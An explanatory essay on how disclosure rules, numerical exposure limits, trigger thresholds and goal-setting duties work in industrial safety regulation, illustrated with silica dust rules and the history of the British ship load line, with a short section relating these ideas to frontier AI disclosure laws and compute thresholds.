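# Public disclosure and fixed numerical limits in industrial safety regulation, and what they imply for AI safety thresholds

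## What disclosure rules and numerical limits are

Industrial safety regulation is the body of law by which governments limit the harm that factories, mines, ships and other dangerous enterprises do to workers and the public. Some of its rules require a firm to publish information about a danger, and others set a numerical limit that the firm may not exceed. In several industries disclosure came first, and the legislature set a limit some years after people outside the trade learned of the danger. How much each step improved safety is harder to establish than the familiar accounts suggest, partly because writers on the subject use the same few terms for quite different rules.

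### One factory under four laws

Suppose a workshop cuts stone countertops. Its saws release respirable crystalline silica, which is quartz (or one of two related minerals) in particles fine enough to breathe in. The dust can cause cancer and damage the lungs and kidneys. A government that wants people to breathe in less of it could write at least four different laws.

**Mandatory disclosure** is a legal duty to report a hazard, an accident or a breach in a form the public can see. For example, a law could require a workshop's owner to publish its dust readings. The owner complies by publishing them on time, however bad they are. Any improvement has to come from neighbours, customers or journalists who act on the readings, or from an owner who wants to avoid giving them a reason to act. OSHA's *Respirable crystalline silica*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule for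 factories, requires less than this. Within 15 working days of an exposure assessment, an employer must give each affected employee the results in writing or post them where all affected employees can see them. This is not mandatory disclosure, because the employer does not have to tell the public.

The law could also set a level that the air must stay below. The OSHA rule does this too: no employee's exposure may exceed 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. If a sawyer spends four hours in air at 80 micrograms and four in air at 10, the average is (4 × 80 + 4 × 10) ÷ 8 = 45, and the employer is within the law, although the air was well above 50 for half the shift. The figure of 50 is a **numerical limit**, a legal maximum or minimum, stated as a number, that a regulated firm must not breach. The rule around it is a **performance standard**. *Performance-Based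 Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) defines this as a standard that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the firm. Firms seldom have complete freedom over the means. OSHA counts exposure as if the worker wore no respirator, and an employer must do what is feasible with engineering controls and working methods before turning to masks, so employers mostly cannot rely on masks alone, which would be the cheapest way to protect workers' lungs.

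A third law would specify the filter. This is a **specification standard**, which fixes the design or the equipment. The American silica rule for construction sites has a table of them, which West Virginia University's *Specified Exposure Control Methods When Working with Materials Containing Crystalline Silica* reproduces. One entry requires a dust collector with at least the airflow that the tool's manufacturer recommends and a filter that is at least 99% efficient. The entry for walk-behind saws requires a continuous feed of water to the blade. Under the rule, as set out in the Vermont Department of Labor's *Respirable crystalline silica*, a contractor can either use the listed equipment or measure the air to keep silica within a limit. An inspector can check the equipment by looking at the saw, whereas checking the air takes a sampler, a full shift and a laboratory.

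The fourth approach, used in British law, has neither a filter nor a numerical limit. As the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes it, the Health and Safety at Work Act sets out what those who create a risk must achieve but leaves open how. This is a **goal-setting duty**, which requires them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning of that phrase from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner must take a safety measure unless they can show that the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The law may therefore require a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people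 is plainly not. Most cases lie between these extremes, and for those HSE's inspectors usually compare the workplace with recognised good practice in the trade instead of doing a calculation. HSE concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, since both the owner and the inspector must exercise judgement.

Real regimes mix these laws, and people often label the mixture inconsistently. In the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a committee advising American regulators sorted rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to the harm or the whole of it. On this scheme the filter is a means and the dust limit an end, each aimed at one contributor, while a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards is an end aimed at the whole. Disclosure has no fixed place, because its purpose may be to inform a buyer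 or to make the firm notice its own part in the problem. The committee also observed that officials use "performance-based" both for limits on results and for rules that require a firm to analyse its risks and run a safety programme. The second kind dictates how managers must work but sets no required result, so a claim that performance-based regulation succeeded somewhere is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was in force.

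### Four kinds of number

A number in a safety law need not be a limit on harm, or a limit at all.

The silica rule's 50-microgram cap is an **exposure limit**, the highest permitted concentration or dose of a harmful agent at a workplace. An emission limit sets a similar maximum for what leaves the chimney. In both cases, someone can measure the air to check whether the firm has complied.

A design specification can be just as precise without guaranteeing any particular air quality. OSHA defines a high-efficiency filter as one that removes at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, but fitting one to a badly sealed hood can leave the workshop as dusty as before.

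A limit can also apply to calculated risk. HSE treats a risk as a likelihood together with a measure of the effect, for instance an annual chance of a fatal accident at work below one in 100,000. A law that capped such a figure would contain a **risk threshold**, a limit on the estimated probability of a harm of stated severity. Coglianese and colleagues recorded a discussion in which regulators and academics distinguished standards that rest on measurement, such as a continuous monitor in a smokestack, from standards that rest on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. For rare catastrophes only prediction is available, because even a long record without accidents hardly distinguishes plants that meet a limit from plants that far exceed it. Suppose the law caps the chance of a major explosion at one in 10,000 per plant per year, and 100 plants run for 20 years without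 one. The probability of such a record is about 82% if every plant exactly meets the cap, and still about 37% if every plant is five times as dangerous as the law allows.

The last kind of number, a **trigger threshold**, imposes further duties on a firm that crosses it but forbids nothing by itself. The silica rule contains one at 25 micrograms, which OSHA calls the action level. A workshop whose first measurement is 20 may stop measuring. A workshop at 40 is lawful, but the employer must measure again within six months and offer free medical examinations, including a chest X-ray and a lung function test, to anyone who works at or above the action level for 30 or more days a year. At 60, the employer is over the limit and must mark off the area, put up warning signs, tell the workers what corrective action is under way and measure again within three months.

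As the workshop at 60 shows, a limit usually acts as a trigger as well, but a trigger need not be a limit. People who call both "thresholds" miss this difference, which matters most when the number is wrong. A trigger that is too low makes some harmless firms carry out measurements and X-rays, whereas a limit that is too low can close them. Legislators can therefore accept a much rougher number for a trigger than for a limit. But a law with many triggers may still contain no point at which a firm has to stop.

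### Three kinds of publicity

"Exposing the danger to the public" covers at least three activities, and only some of them are law.

Campaigns and newspaper investigations are not regulatory tools, however much they achieve, because private people run them and no statute requires them to start, specifies what they must measure or keeps them going once readers lose interest. Such publicity has often preceded numerical limits. For example, the British member of Parliament Samuel Plimsoll campaigned against overloaded ships before the law fixed how deeply a ship could be loaded. The sequence was probably less regular than it looks, because historians have written about the campaigns that ended in a statute and mostly not about those that ended in nothing.

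A published accident inquiry has official standing and can examine in detail causes that a firm would never volunteer. But it takes place only after an accident, and it covers a single event at one firm. Readers can't tell from one inquiry whether other firms in the industry were safer or just luckier.

Routine mandated reporting is the kind of disclosure that counts as a regulatory tool, because the law requires it on a schedule. The best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which dates from 1988 and requires factories to report their toxic emissions to air, water and soil every year in a central database. Readers can use it to compare factories with one another and from year to year. Toffel and Dowell recount in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* that Congress created it amid public alarm over the disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The inventory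 itself did not cap emissions, which shows that although scandals often lead to numerical limits, they can also lead to disclosure requirements.

### Why the question arises for AI

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several American states have taken the first step, disclosure, in regulating it. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, follow it and publish it on its website, according to the bill's digest at CalMatters. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The numbers in these laws determine whom they cover. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, bases coverage on the computation that went into a model and the developer's revenue, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's choice as a response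 to a dilemma. Early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected, so the state first makes companies produce evidence. The second step, setting fixed limits, is in dispute. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found no standard in California law that a frontier model must meet before release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported on November 18 that California officials have recommended legislation with safety and security standards.

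A **compute threshold** is a trigger threshold stated as the amount of computation used to train an AI model. It is measured in **FLOPs**, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. A **capability threshold** is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supports counting computation because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify in advance the systems that deserve attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) ranks computation as a poorer proxy for risk than capability, which is itself imperfect, and warns against using computation to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In the terms of the stone workshop example, computation may serve as an action level but should not serve as the exposure limit.

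### The kinds of evidence

Several participants in the 2002 workshop thought performance standards were preferable to design standards in the vast majority of situations, but they recognised that hardly any empirical work supported this view. Evidence is scarce partly because the failures are rare. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, from the Transportation Research Board (part of the National Academies), points out that it is inherently difficult to judge a rule whose main purpose is to reduce failures that hardly ever happen.

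Researchers can do better where events are common. Toffel and Dowell, with Anil Doshi, compared how different kinds of factory behaved after the government lengthened the list of chemicals they had to report. Historians lack such natural experiments and must choose their cases. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers looking to other industries for lessons about advanced AI have largely picked those industries by intuition. They scored US federal agencies on measures such as the number of restrictive terms in their rules and the fines they had imposed on large companies, and the Environmental Protection Agency scored highest. They also tried to score agencies' attention to improbable catastrophes, the measure most directly relevant to fears about AI, but had to discard the results as invalid.

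| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which rule should work better, given assumptions about what firms and regulators know and want | Whether the assumptions hold in a particular industry |
| Case histories | The order of events, who resisted, how firms got round a rule | What would have happened without the rule; whether the case is typical |
| Statistical studies | How far behaviour changed, compared with firms or years that the rule did not touch | Effects on disasters too rare to count; real changes, if firms misreport their own figures |
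| Exposure and disease records | Whether the air became cleaner and fewer workers fell ill | Which of several causes was responsible; present conditions, where a disease takes decades to appear |
| Court, rulemaking and cost records | Where a limit outran the law or the evidence, and how long a revision took | How the ordinary, undisputed rule fared; true costs, when the estimates come from interested parties |
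| Risk calculations | Which design is safer, and which failure adds most to the danger | Whether the total is right, if accidents are too few to check it |
| Legal texts, tests and incident reports for AI | What developers must do, what they have published, how models behaved under test | Whether harm has fallen; incidents that nobody noticed or reported |

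## What theory predicts about disclosure and fixed limits

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, firms would disclose their dangers even if no law required it. These conditions rarely hold in full, but they help identify when a disclosure law is needed, when it is useless, and when only a fixed limit will work.

### Why a safe firm might publish unprompted

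Suppose five employers compete for the same workers, and their injury risks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per 1,000 workers a year. Each employer knows its own risk, but workers know only the range, and they want an extra $100 a year for each injury per 1,000 that they expect. If every employer keeps quiet, workers assume the average risk, 3, and each employer pays an extra $300 per worker. The safest employer can then save $200 per worker by proving that its risk is 1. The average among the other four is now 3.5, so the employer at 2 can save $150 per worker by publishing too. That raises the average to 4, so the employer at 3 publishes, which raises it to 4.5, so the employer at 4 publishes. Only the employer at 5 is still silent, and workers can infer its risk from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

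Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples who may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Buyers can reason this way without any past dealings with the seller, as long as they can work out who would gain from keeping quiet, so the result holds even for a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman whose customer can tell when he is withholding information.

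Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, informing buyers cannot justify a law that requires it. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", since the theorem fails once disclosure is costly. It also fails in several other ways, which call for different laws.

### What happens when an assumption fails

In the example, employers cannot lie. Grossman assumed either that the law forbids false statements or that anyone can check the claim after the sale, as with the weight of a diamond. If the employer at 5 can claim to be at 1 without penalty, workers will ignore all such claims, and the safest employer will have no way to stand out. A duty to publish does not solve this, because a firm can publish a false figure, but an inspector with access to the injury records might. Grossman also considered warranties as a substitute for proof. If the seller will compensate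 a buyer in full for a breakdown, the buyer does not need to know how likely one is. An employer could likewise promise to compensate injured workers in full, although no payment can compensate a worker who has died.

Full voluntary disclosure also requires that proof be cheap. If an audit of the injury records costs $120 a worker, the employers at 1 and 2 still publish, but the employer at 3 would spend $120 to cut its wage premium by $100. It stays silent along with the two worst, and workers treat all three as a 4. A mandate would reveal their records, but it would require five audits instead of two. The extra expense can be worthwhile only if fewer people get hurt, because otherwise disclosure just raises pay at some firms and lowers it at others. Grossman also warned that under a broad mandate, a seller who must reveal every material fact and fears a lawsuit over any omission may publish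 so much that buyers can no longer find what matters.

For silence to signal a bad figure, workers must know that the employer has the figure. Suppose half of all employers, whatever their risk, have never counted their injuries, and workers cannot tell which half. Of every ten employers, five have not counted and average 3, while two have counted and are hiding figures of 4 and 5. Workers therefore estimate a silent employer's figure at (5 × 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 7, or about 3.4, so the employers at 4 and 5 do better by staying silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows more generally that when a seller might have no conclusive evidence, some information always stays hidden. A duty to publish whatever a firm already knows would not solve this, because a firm that expected bad figures could decline to count, so the law has to require measurement as well.

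Unravelling also needs an attentive and suspicious audience. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the customer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, if an employer has twenty safety indicators and its workers will read only three, it publishes its best three. Wary workers infer that the other seventeen are no better, but not how much worse they are. Unwary workers assume that a silent employer is average, so employers at 4 and 5 can stay silent and be taken for a 3. A mandate can help here by fixing which figures appear and in what form, but not if workers read nothing.

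Finally, the audience must be able to act on the information. A miner in a town with one mine may learn that the risk is 5 and have nowhere else to work. Neighbours who breathe a factory's fumes have even less leverage, since they often buy nothing from it and have no wage to renegotiate. In these cases even perfect disclosure may not reduce the danger, and the argument for a limit is strongest.

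### From publication to a safer plant

The models stop once the audience knows the truth, but a regulator wants the plant to change, which takes several more steps. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) argued that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the firms that supply it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), an earlier working paper by the same four researchers, sets out the full sequence. The law makes firms produce new information. Users notice it, understand it and act differently. The firm then notices the change, decides that it matters and responds.

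For disclosure to reduce risk, people must also respond to it in the right way. A shopper might read nutrition labels and pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which doesn't lower his risk of heart disease. Similarly, a manufacturer may replace a chemical that it has to report with a more toxic one that it doesn't.

Fung and colleagues contrast restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County with the much less successful attempts by American states to publicise medical errors in hospitals. Restaurants display a grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners see it as they choose, and managers soon notice if customers stay away. Few people are present when a medical error occurs, it takes an expert to tell one from an unavoidable bad outcome, and a patient with an emergency and a restrictive insurance plan has little choice of hospital. Most industrial plants are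 more like hospitals, because their worst accidents are rare and hard to interpret, and few of the people at risk are choosing between plants. Fung and colleagues give limited choice as one reason why American rules on labelling hazardous substances at work had little impact, since workers could not easily leave or change conditions.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the chain is almost never completed. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they surveyed evidence on loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and other disclosures, and concluded that failure is inherent in the technique. Lawmakers must choose the right facts and the right number of them. Firms must interpret the mandate, assemble the data and resist the temptation to obstruct. Readers must obtain, understand and analyse the information, often for a decision they have never faced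 before and with many other disclosures to read. If a disclosure had to pass six such tests, each with an independent 80% chance of success, it would succeed about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm by displacing better regulation, because legislators can mandate it and consider the problem dealt with.

Their argument is strongest against the kind of disclosure they define, a standard form given to an individual who is about to make a choice. But an accident register can work without most people reading it, provided that a union, a newspaper or an insurer does. The links are also not independent, since a firm that expects trouble may act before anyone reads the disclosure. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures became public.

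In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) review the psychological research and find that disclosure often changes the firms that provide the information, even where it hardly affects recipients, who have limited attention and misjudge probabilities. They see this effect on firms as the main reason for hope about disclosure. One mechanism is the "telltale heart effect", in which disclosers, like the murderer in Poe's story, overestimate how much others notice. Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. An adviser who has admitted a conflict of interest may feel free to give more biased advice, which psychologists call moral licensing. And if firms improve only because they overestimate how much attention they receive, the improvement should fade as they learn that nobody is looking, which is a reason to track the effects of a disclosure law beyond its first few years.

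Published figures can also put pressure on firms through rankings. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, proposed this as an explanation for the fall in reported emissions under the US Toxics Release Inventory. In their account, the public targets the worst polluters, so the effective standard becomes whatever informed citizens will tolerate, and it can tighten without any change in the law. In the example of the five employers, campaigners would press the one at 5 until its figure fell below 4, and then press both it and the one at 4. A legal limit of 3 would force both down to 3 and give nobody a reason to go further. But campaigners can only target what the ranking measures, and the Inventory records how much factories release, not how toxic the releases are or who is exposed. Fung and O'Rourke also concede that many firms cut their emissions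 though no campaign had targeted them, so pressure on the worst polluters cannot fully explain the fall.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article based on case studies, is more sceptical about public and market pressure. It notes that professional investors seek out company accounts and stock prices quickly reflect them, whereas very few people look up the toxic releases near their homes. The article finds that persuasion and economic incentives do not drive changes in environmental behaviour, and that disclosure duties backed by a legal mechanism show the most promise. If so, disclosure and limits complement each other more than they compete. For example, a neighbour who learns that a factory emits 60 units can do much more with that figure if the legal limit is 50.

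### A fixed limit or a judgement in each case

A legislature that forbids something must also choose whether to set a numerical limit. Lawyers call a legal requirement a rule if the legislature or agency fixes its content before anyone acts, as with a numerical limit. They call it a standard if a judge or inspector works out its content afterwards, case by case, as with Britain's goal-setting duty. This sense of "standard" is unrelated to performance and specification standards, which are usually rules.

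*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules cost more to write because someone must study the problem in advance, while standards cost more to apply because someone must study the problem again in each case and firms must pay for advice on how the standard will be applied.

Suppose the same control costs 40 at each of two plants, but prevents harm worth 10 at the first and 100 at the second. A limit that forces both to install it prevents harm worth 110 at a cost of 80, a net gain of 30. An official who judged each plant correctly would require the control only at the second, for a gain of 60 minus the cost of judging. If judging costs 15 per plant, both approaches gain 30. If it costs more, the fixed limit does better, even though it makes the first plant spend 40 to prevent harm worth 10.

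The official may also be wrong. Suppose judgement is free but the official errs at each plant with probability *e*. A wrong decision at the first plant wastes 30, and one at the second forgoes 60, so the expected gain is 60 − 90*e*. An official who errs more than a third of the time does worse than the crude limit. If judgement costs 10 a plant, the limit is better once the official errs more than one time in nine.

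Kaplow also put great weight on how often a rule applies. If judgement costs 20 per plant, it yields 20 per pair of plants, compared with 30 for the limit. The limit's advantage is then 10 per pair, so if the research and rulemaking behind it cost 200, it is worthwhile only when it governs more than 20 pairs. Fixed limits therefore suit hazards that recur in much the same form at many sites, such as dust from saws, more than those at a handful of unusual installations, where they are a poor fit unless the potential harm is so large that nobody wants to wait for a judgement after the event.

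A limit can also vary by location. If the harmful plant is the one near houses, the agency can apply the limit only within a kilometre of houses and gain the full 60 with little case-by-case judgment, until firms find out how to move the boundary. Cheaper technology also helps, because if the price of the control fell from 40 to 8, even the first plant would be worth controlling and a uniform limit would waste nothing.

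### Results, equipment or management

For some hazards, neither a fixed numerical limit nor a judge's ruling works well. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) classify regulation by the stage of production at which the government intervenes. A performance standard regulates the output, and a specification standard regulates the equipment and methods. **Management-based regulation** regulates the planning, by requiring each firm to analyse its own hazards and to write and follow procedures to control them.

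The choice of rule depends on whether the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost and whether the firms are much alike. If it can measure the result, it can set a limit and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If the firms are alike, it can prescribe equipment, since what works at one will work at the rest. Stone-cutting meets both conditions, which is why an American contractor can choose between the water sprays listed in the rule and a limit on dust in the air. Chemical plants may meet neither, because each has its own processes and the regulator cannot measure an explosion that has not happened. It may then have to rely on each firm's knowledge of its own plant.

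Under management-based regulation, a firm that gains from planning well may do so, but one whose managers see planning only as an expense can write a plan that satisfies the inspector and changes nothing on the shop floor. The regulator then has to judge the quality of the plan, which brings back much of the expense of case-by-case judgement. California's SB 53 combines management-based regulation with mandatory disclosure by requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks.

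### Conditions that evidence can test

The theories imply six conditions for success, some more important for disclosure and others for fixed limits. Each is listed below with the evidence that would count against it.

1. The hazard is measurable. Different inspectors should get similar readings at the same plant. If limits on things that nobody could measure reliably reduced harm just as much, this condition would be wrong.

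2. The measured quantity has a known link to harm. Deaths or illnesses should fall where the number falls, after whatever delay the disease involves. A number that improves while the harm does not is probably measuring the wrong thing, or firms have found a substitute that is just as dangerous.

3. Someone with leverage uses the information. Disclosure should change more at firms that face mobile workers, organised neighbours, insurers or prosecutors than at firms that face none of them. Equal change at both would favour the view that firms react to publication itself.

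4. A remedy is available at a bearable cost. Firms should comply faster where working equipment is already on sale. Where it is not, the theory predicts closures, exemptions and evasion.

5. An independent party checks the figures. Reported numbers should stay close to outside measurements where inspections are frequent, and drift away from them where firms report on trust.

6. The law provides a way to revise the number. A fixed limit saves the cost of judgement only while the facts behind it hold. The gap between the legal limit and what scientists know, or what engineers can achieve, should be widest where revision is slowest.

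## The ship load line, 1873 to 1930, as a case history

A load line is a mark on a ship's side that must stay above the water however much cargo the ship carries. It is the standard example of a legislature setting a numerical limit on a danger that a campaigner had exposed. Britain took seventeen years to set the limit, and for most of that time the law required a line but let each shipowner decide where to paint it.

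### From a book to a painted line

Sailors knew about overloading long before the public did, but they had little power to refuse it. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety*, a prison inspector reported in about 1855 that nine out of 12 prisoners in the jails of south-west England were sailors, serving 12 weeks for refusing to sail in ships they thought unseaworthy. William Glover's *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation* (2020) recounts that a parliamentary select committee listed the causes of shipwreck in 1836, including poor design and insurance so generous that an owner could profit from a wreck. The House of Commons rejected an 1837 bill to examine ships' officers after the president of the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for shipping, called the examinations an unjust interference with the shipping interest.

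Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant, entered Parliament in 1868 and began campaigning against overloading two years later, after meeting a Newcastle merchant who was already doing so. His book *Our Seamen*, published in January 1873, blamed deaths at sea on rotten ships, corrupt owners and unsafe loading. The outcry led the government to announce a Royal Commission on Unseaworthy Ships in March. In its preliminary report that September, the Commission declined to recommend a fixed line based on the ratio of freeboard (the height of the deck above the water at the ship's side) to the depth of the hold. The commissioners remained open to other formulas, but their final report in July 1874 recommended no load line.

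By then Plimsoll had introduced a bill to make the Board of Trade mark a fixed line on ships. It failed by three votes in June 1874. The narrow defeat forced Sir Charles Adderley, the new president of the Board, to bring in a government bill. When ministers withdrew it in July 1875 as the session ran out, Plimsoll shook his fist in the prime minister's face, and the public took his side. Within weeks Parliament had passed a temporary Act that let the Board detain ships it thought unseaworthy and required each owner to mark the depth beyond which he did not intend to load. The marking requirement came from Charles Norwood, a shipowner and member of Parliament who had sued Plimsoll over the book and lost. An Act of 1876 made the requirement permanent.

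The owner's line was closer to mandatory disclosure than to a numerical limit, since the owner had to reveal how deep he meant to load but could choose any depth. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Adderley told the Commons in February 1876 that he expected the line to work because, if a ship sank, its insurers could assume that the owner had loaded it to the line, and he would have to prove otherwise. Another reason was that the line appeared in the crew's contract, which gave them grounds to complain. Some Liverpool owners had painted their lines absurdly high to ridicule the Act, but Adderley said that they had since moved them, partly because each misleading mark risked a £100 penalty.

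Plimsoll replied that one of Adderley's own supporters had said many ships at his port might as well have had the line on the funnel. Other owners marked a fair line at home but submerged it when they loaded in the Black Sea, and the Act set no penalty for doing so. Thomas Farrer, the Board's most senior official, told a select committee in 1880 that he had never liked the owner's line and thought Parliament should drop it.

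Ministers did not fix the line themselves because they wanted to hold the owner responsible for the whole ship. The 1876 bill therefore made it a crime to send a ship to sea in a condition that endangered life, unless the owner could show that he had taken reasonable precautions. Plimsoll wanted an official certificate of seaworthiness for every ship, but his opponents pointed out that an owner who held one could use it as a defence in court. The objection was fair, but the general duty was hard to enforce because, as Plimsoll observed, the people who could have given evidence had usually drowned. Adderley counted no successful prosecutions under the 1854 law and believed there had been only two under the 1871 law.

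Adderley also believed that nobody could write a general rule for loading. He had asked 12 experts from the Board and two shipping bodies to find one, and they gave up on the third day. Plimsoll agreed that there could be no general rule, but he thought Adderley had set the experts the wrong problem, and that any two of them could easily find a safe line for a particular ship. In the previous section's terms, both men expected a standard to work better than a rule.

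### The quarrel over Plimsoll's facts

John Glover, a London shipowner and an active member of the city's Statistical Society, answered *Our Seamen* in 1873 with Plimsoll's own figures. Plimsoll had claimed that many ships went to sea so rotten that only fair weather could bring them to port, but he had also noted that fairly new ships were lost in greater proportion than old ones. In his figures, bad weather caused the most wrecks. Careless crews caused about a third as many as weather, and defects in the ship or its equipment caused just over half as many as carelessness. Deaths had fallen by 200 between 1861 and 1871, although trade had grown. Glover insisted that anyone judging the danger should compare the losses with all of that trade.

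These points weakened the charge of rot more than the charge of overloading. An owner can overload a new ship as easily as an old one, and if a storm sinks an overloaded ship, the official return may well list bad weather as the cause. The distinction matters because the two dangers need different laws. A load line does not make a ship with a rotten hull any safer, and the official mark may make the ship look approved.

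The Royal Commission also found Plimsoll unreliable. He had testified that the Board of Trade held only three inquiries into wrecks in 1869, but the returns showed 37. The commissioners found no ground for his suggestion that the Board wanted to shield shipowners, and they complained that his witnesses had taken up valuable time. But they credited him with drawing attention to deaths caused by owners' culpable neglect, and for that reason made some allowance for his exaggerations.

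Historians still disagree about how much credit Plimsoll deserves. William Glover describes him as an early version of the modern populist politician and argues that others did most of the hard work, finishing it years after Plimsoll told his constituents in 1878 that his special work was done. William Glover says in a footnote that his great-grandfather was John Glover's brother, and he accepts John Glover's reply almost without question. However, the Commission's criticisms do not depend on either Glover.

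Nicolette Jones, who wrote a book about the campaign, is much more favourable in *Plimsoll at 200* (2024). She credits Plimsoll and his wife Eliza with a decades-long fight against owners who profited from the risks their crews took. She cites Board of Trade reports that 856 ships sank within ten miles of the British coast in 1871 in no more than a strong breeze, and says that overloading and unseaworthiness drowned some 500 seamen a year. She concedes that the lives saved are hard to quantify, but in an earlier interview with the Camden New Journal she said that Plimsoll had almost single-handedly cut drownings in shipwrecks from hundreds a year to "maybe dozens".

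The order of events supports Jones on one point, since ministers acted in March 1873, after the vote of June 1874 and again in July 1875, each time under pressure that Plimsoll had created. Even Adderley, who thought the agitators had exaggerated nearly everything, told the Commons that they had roused Parliament to important purpose. William Glover rightly replies that nobody can know when Parliament would otherwise have dealt with the problem, but the failure in 1837 of James Silk Buckingham, the member who had obtained the earlier inquiry, suggests that the wait could have been long. Publicity did not, however, produce a workable limit, because nobody had yet determined where the line should go.

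### How the tables worked

In late 1883 Joseph Chamberlain, by then president of the Board of Trade and an early supporter of Plimsoll, appointed a committee of experts under Sir Edward Reed, the navy's former chief constructor. In August 1885 the committee agreed unanimously on a set of tables, and an Act of 1890 made the tables binding. The committee had far more time than Adderley's 12 experts, and according to Marine Review (1921), an American shipping journal, it was able to adapt tables that Lloyd's had drawn up in 1882.

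The tables for ordinary ships were based on reserve buoyancy, the share of a hull's watertight volume that remains above the water. A ship with more reserve buoyancy can take in more water before it sinks. The committee required 22% for a steamer 120 feet long and 35% for one 408 feet long. The tables converted these percentages into heights that people could see from the quay.

One page, which survives in NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, a New Zealand digital archive, covers an iron ship 275 feet long and 27 feet 6 inches deep. The surveyor also needs the ship's coefficient of fineness, roughly the fraction of a box of the same length, breadth and depth that the hull would fill. With a coefficient of 0.64, the ship must have a freeboard of 6 feet 1½ inches, and with 0.76 it must have 6 feet 6½ inches. Both heights give a reserve of 30.9%. The sharper hull needs less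 freeboard because it narrows towards the bottom, so a larger share of its volume lies near the deck. The voluntary rule that Lloyd's had introduced in 1835 allowed three inches of freeboard for each foot of depth, which would give about 6 feet 10½ inches for both ships. The example shows one reason the Royal Commission had rejected this kind of formula, which treats hulls of different shapes alike.

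The surveyor then corrected the figure if the ship was unusually long or short for its depth. Ships could load deeper in summer, and those that crossed the North Atlantic in winter needed extra freeboard. Some steamers had an additional upper deck of lighter construction, called a spar deck or an awning deck, and the Board of Trade's *Instructions to surveyors* gave each type its own table. The committee based the freeboard for these ships on hull strength, since a deep load might break a weak ship even if it had plenty of buoyancy.

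All this took expertise, but a surveyor had to do it only once unless somebody altered the ship. The assigning body issued a certificate after checking that the owner had cut the marks permanently into the ship's sides, and customs officers could stop a ship from leaving port without a valid certificate. Once the marks were cut, a dockworker who knew nothing about reserve buoyancy could see whether the water covered them. The first condition from the previous section was that different inspectors measure the hazard alike, and the load line therefore meets it better than most industrial limits do. But the load line measures only depth, and a ship floating at its lawful line could still sink because its cargo shifted or a hatch gave way.

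### The revision of 1906

Section 438 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1894 let the Board of Trade change the tables without a new Act, taking into account the views of the classification societies, private bodies that survey ships and certify their construction. The Board extended the tables to larger ships and new designs in 1898, and in March 1906 it relaxed them. David Lloyd George, then the Board's president, told Parliament that certain modern ships of approved strength could now load six to twelve inches deeper, according to Hansard. Marine Review reported an estimate that the change gave British shipping another million tons of carrying capacity.

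Ministers said that builders now made stronger ships, which was true. But Germany had adopted looser tables for some types of ship in 1903 and 1904, and Lord Muskerry, who spoke for merchant officers in the House of Lords, thought this was the real motive. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1907), he quoted a shipping newspaper's complaint that Britain had failed to raise the Germans to its standard of safety and so had gone down to theirs. He also read out letters from officers, one of whom reported that his old steamer now floated seven inches lower with 170 more tons of cargo, and that the crew called it a submarine. Another said that his company had raised the line on a ship more than sixteen years old by 14 inches, above the maximum that Lloyd George had given. The government answered that old ships qualified if they met the same tests of strength.

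Muskerry also mentioned the *Manningtree*, which had sunk after loading to the new line. The court of inquiry found that the ship was not overloaded "according to the new regulations". Adderley's colleagues had feared in 1876 that an official certificate would excuse the owner, and here the court judged overloading by the official limit even though critics were disputing that limit.

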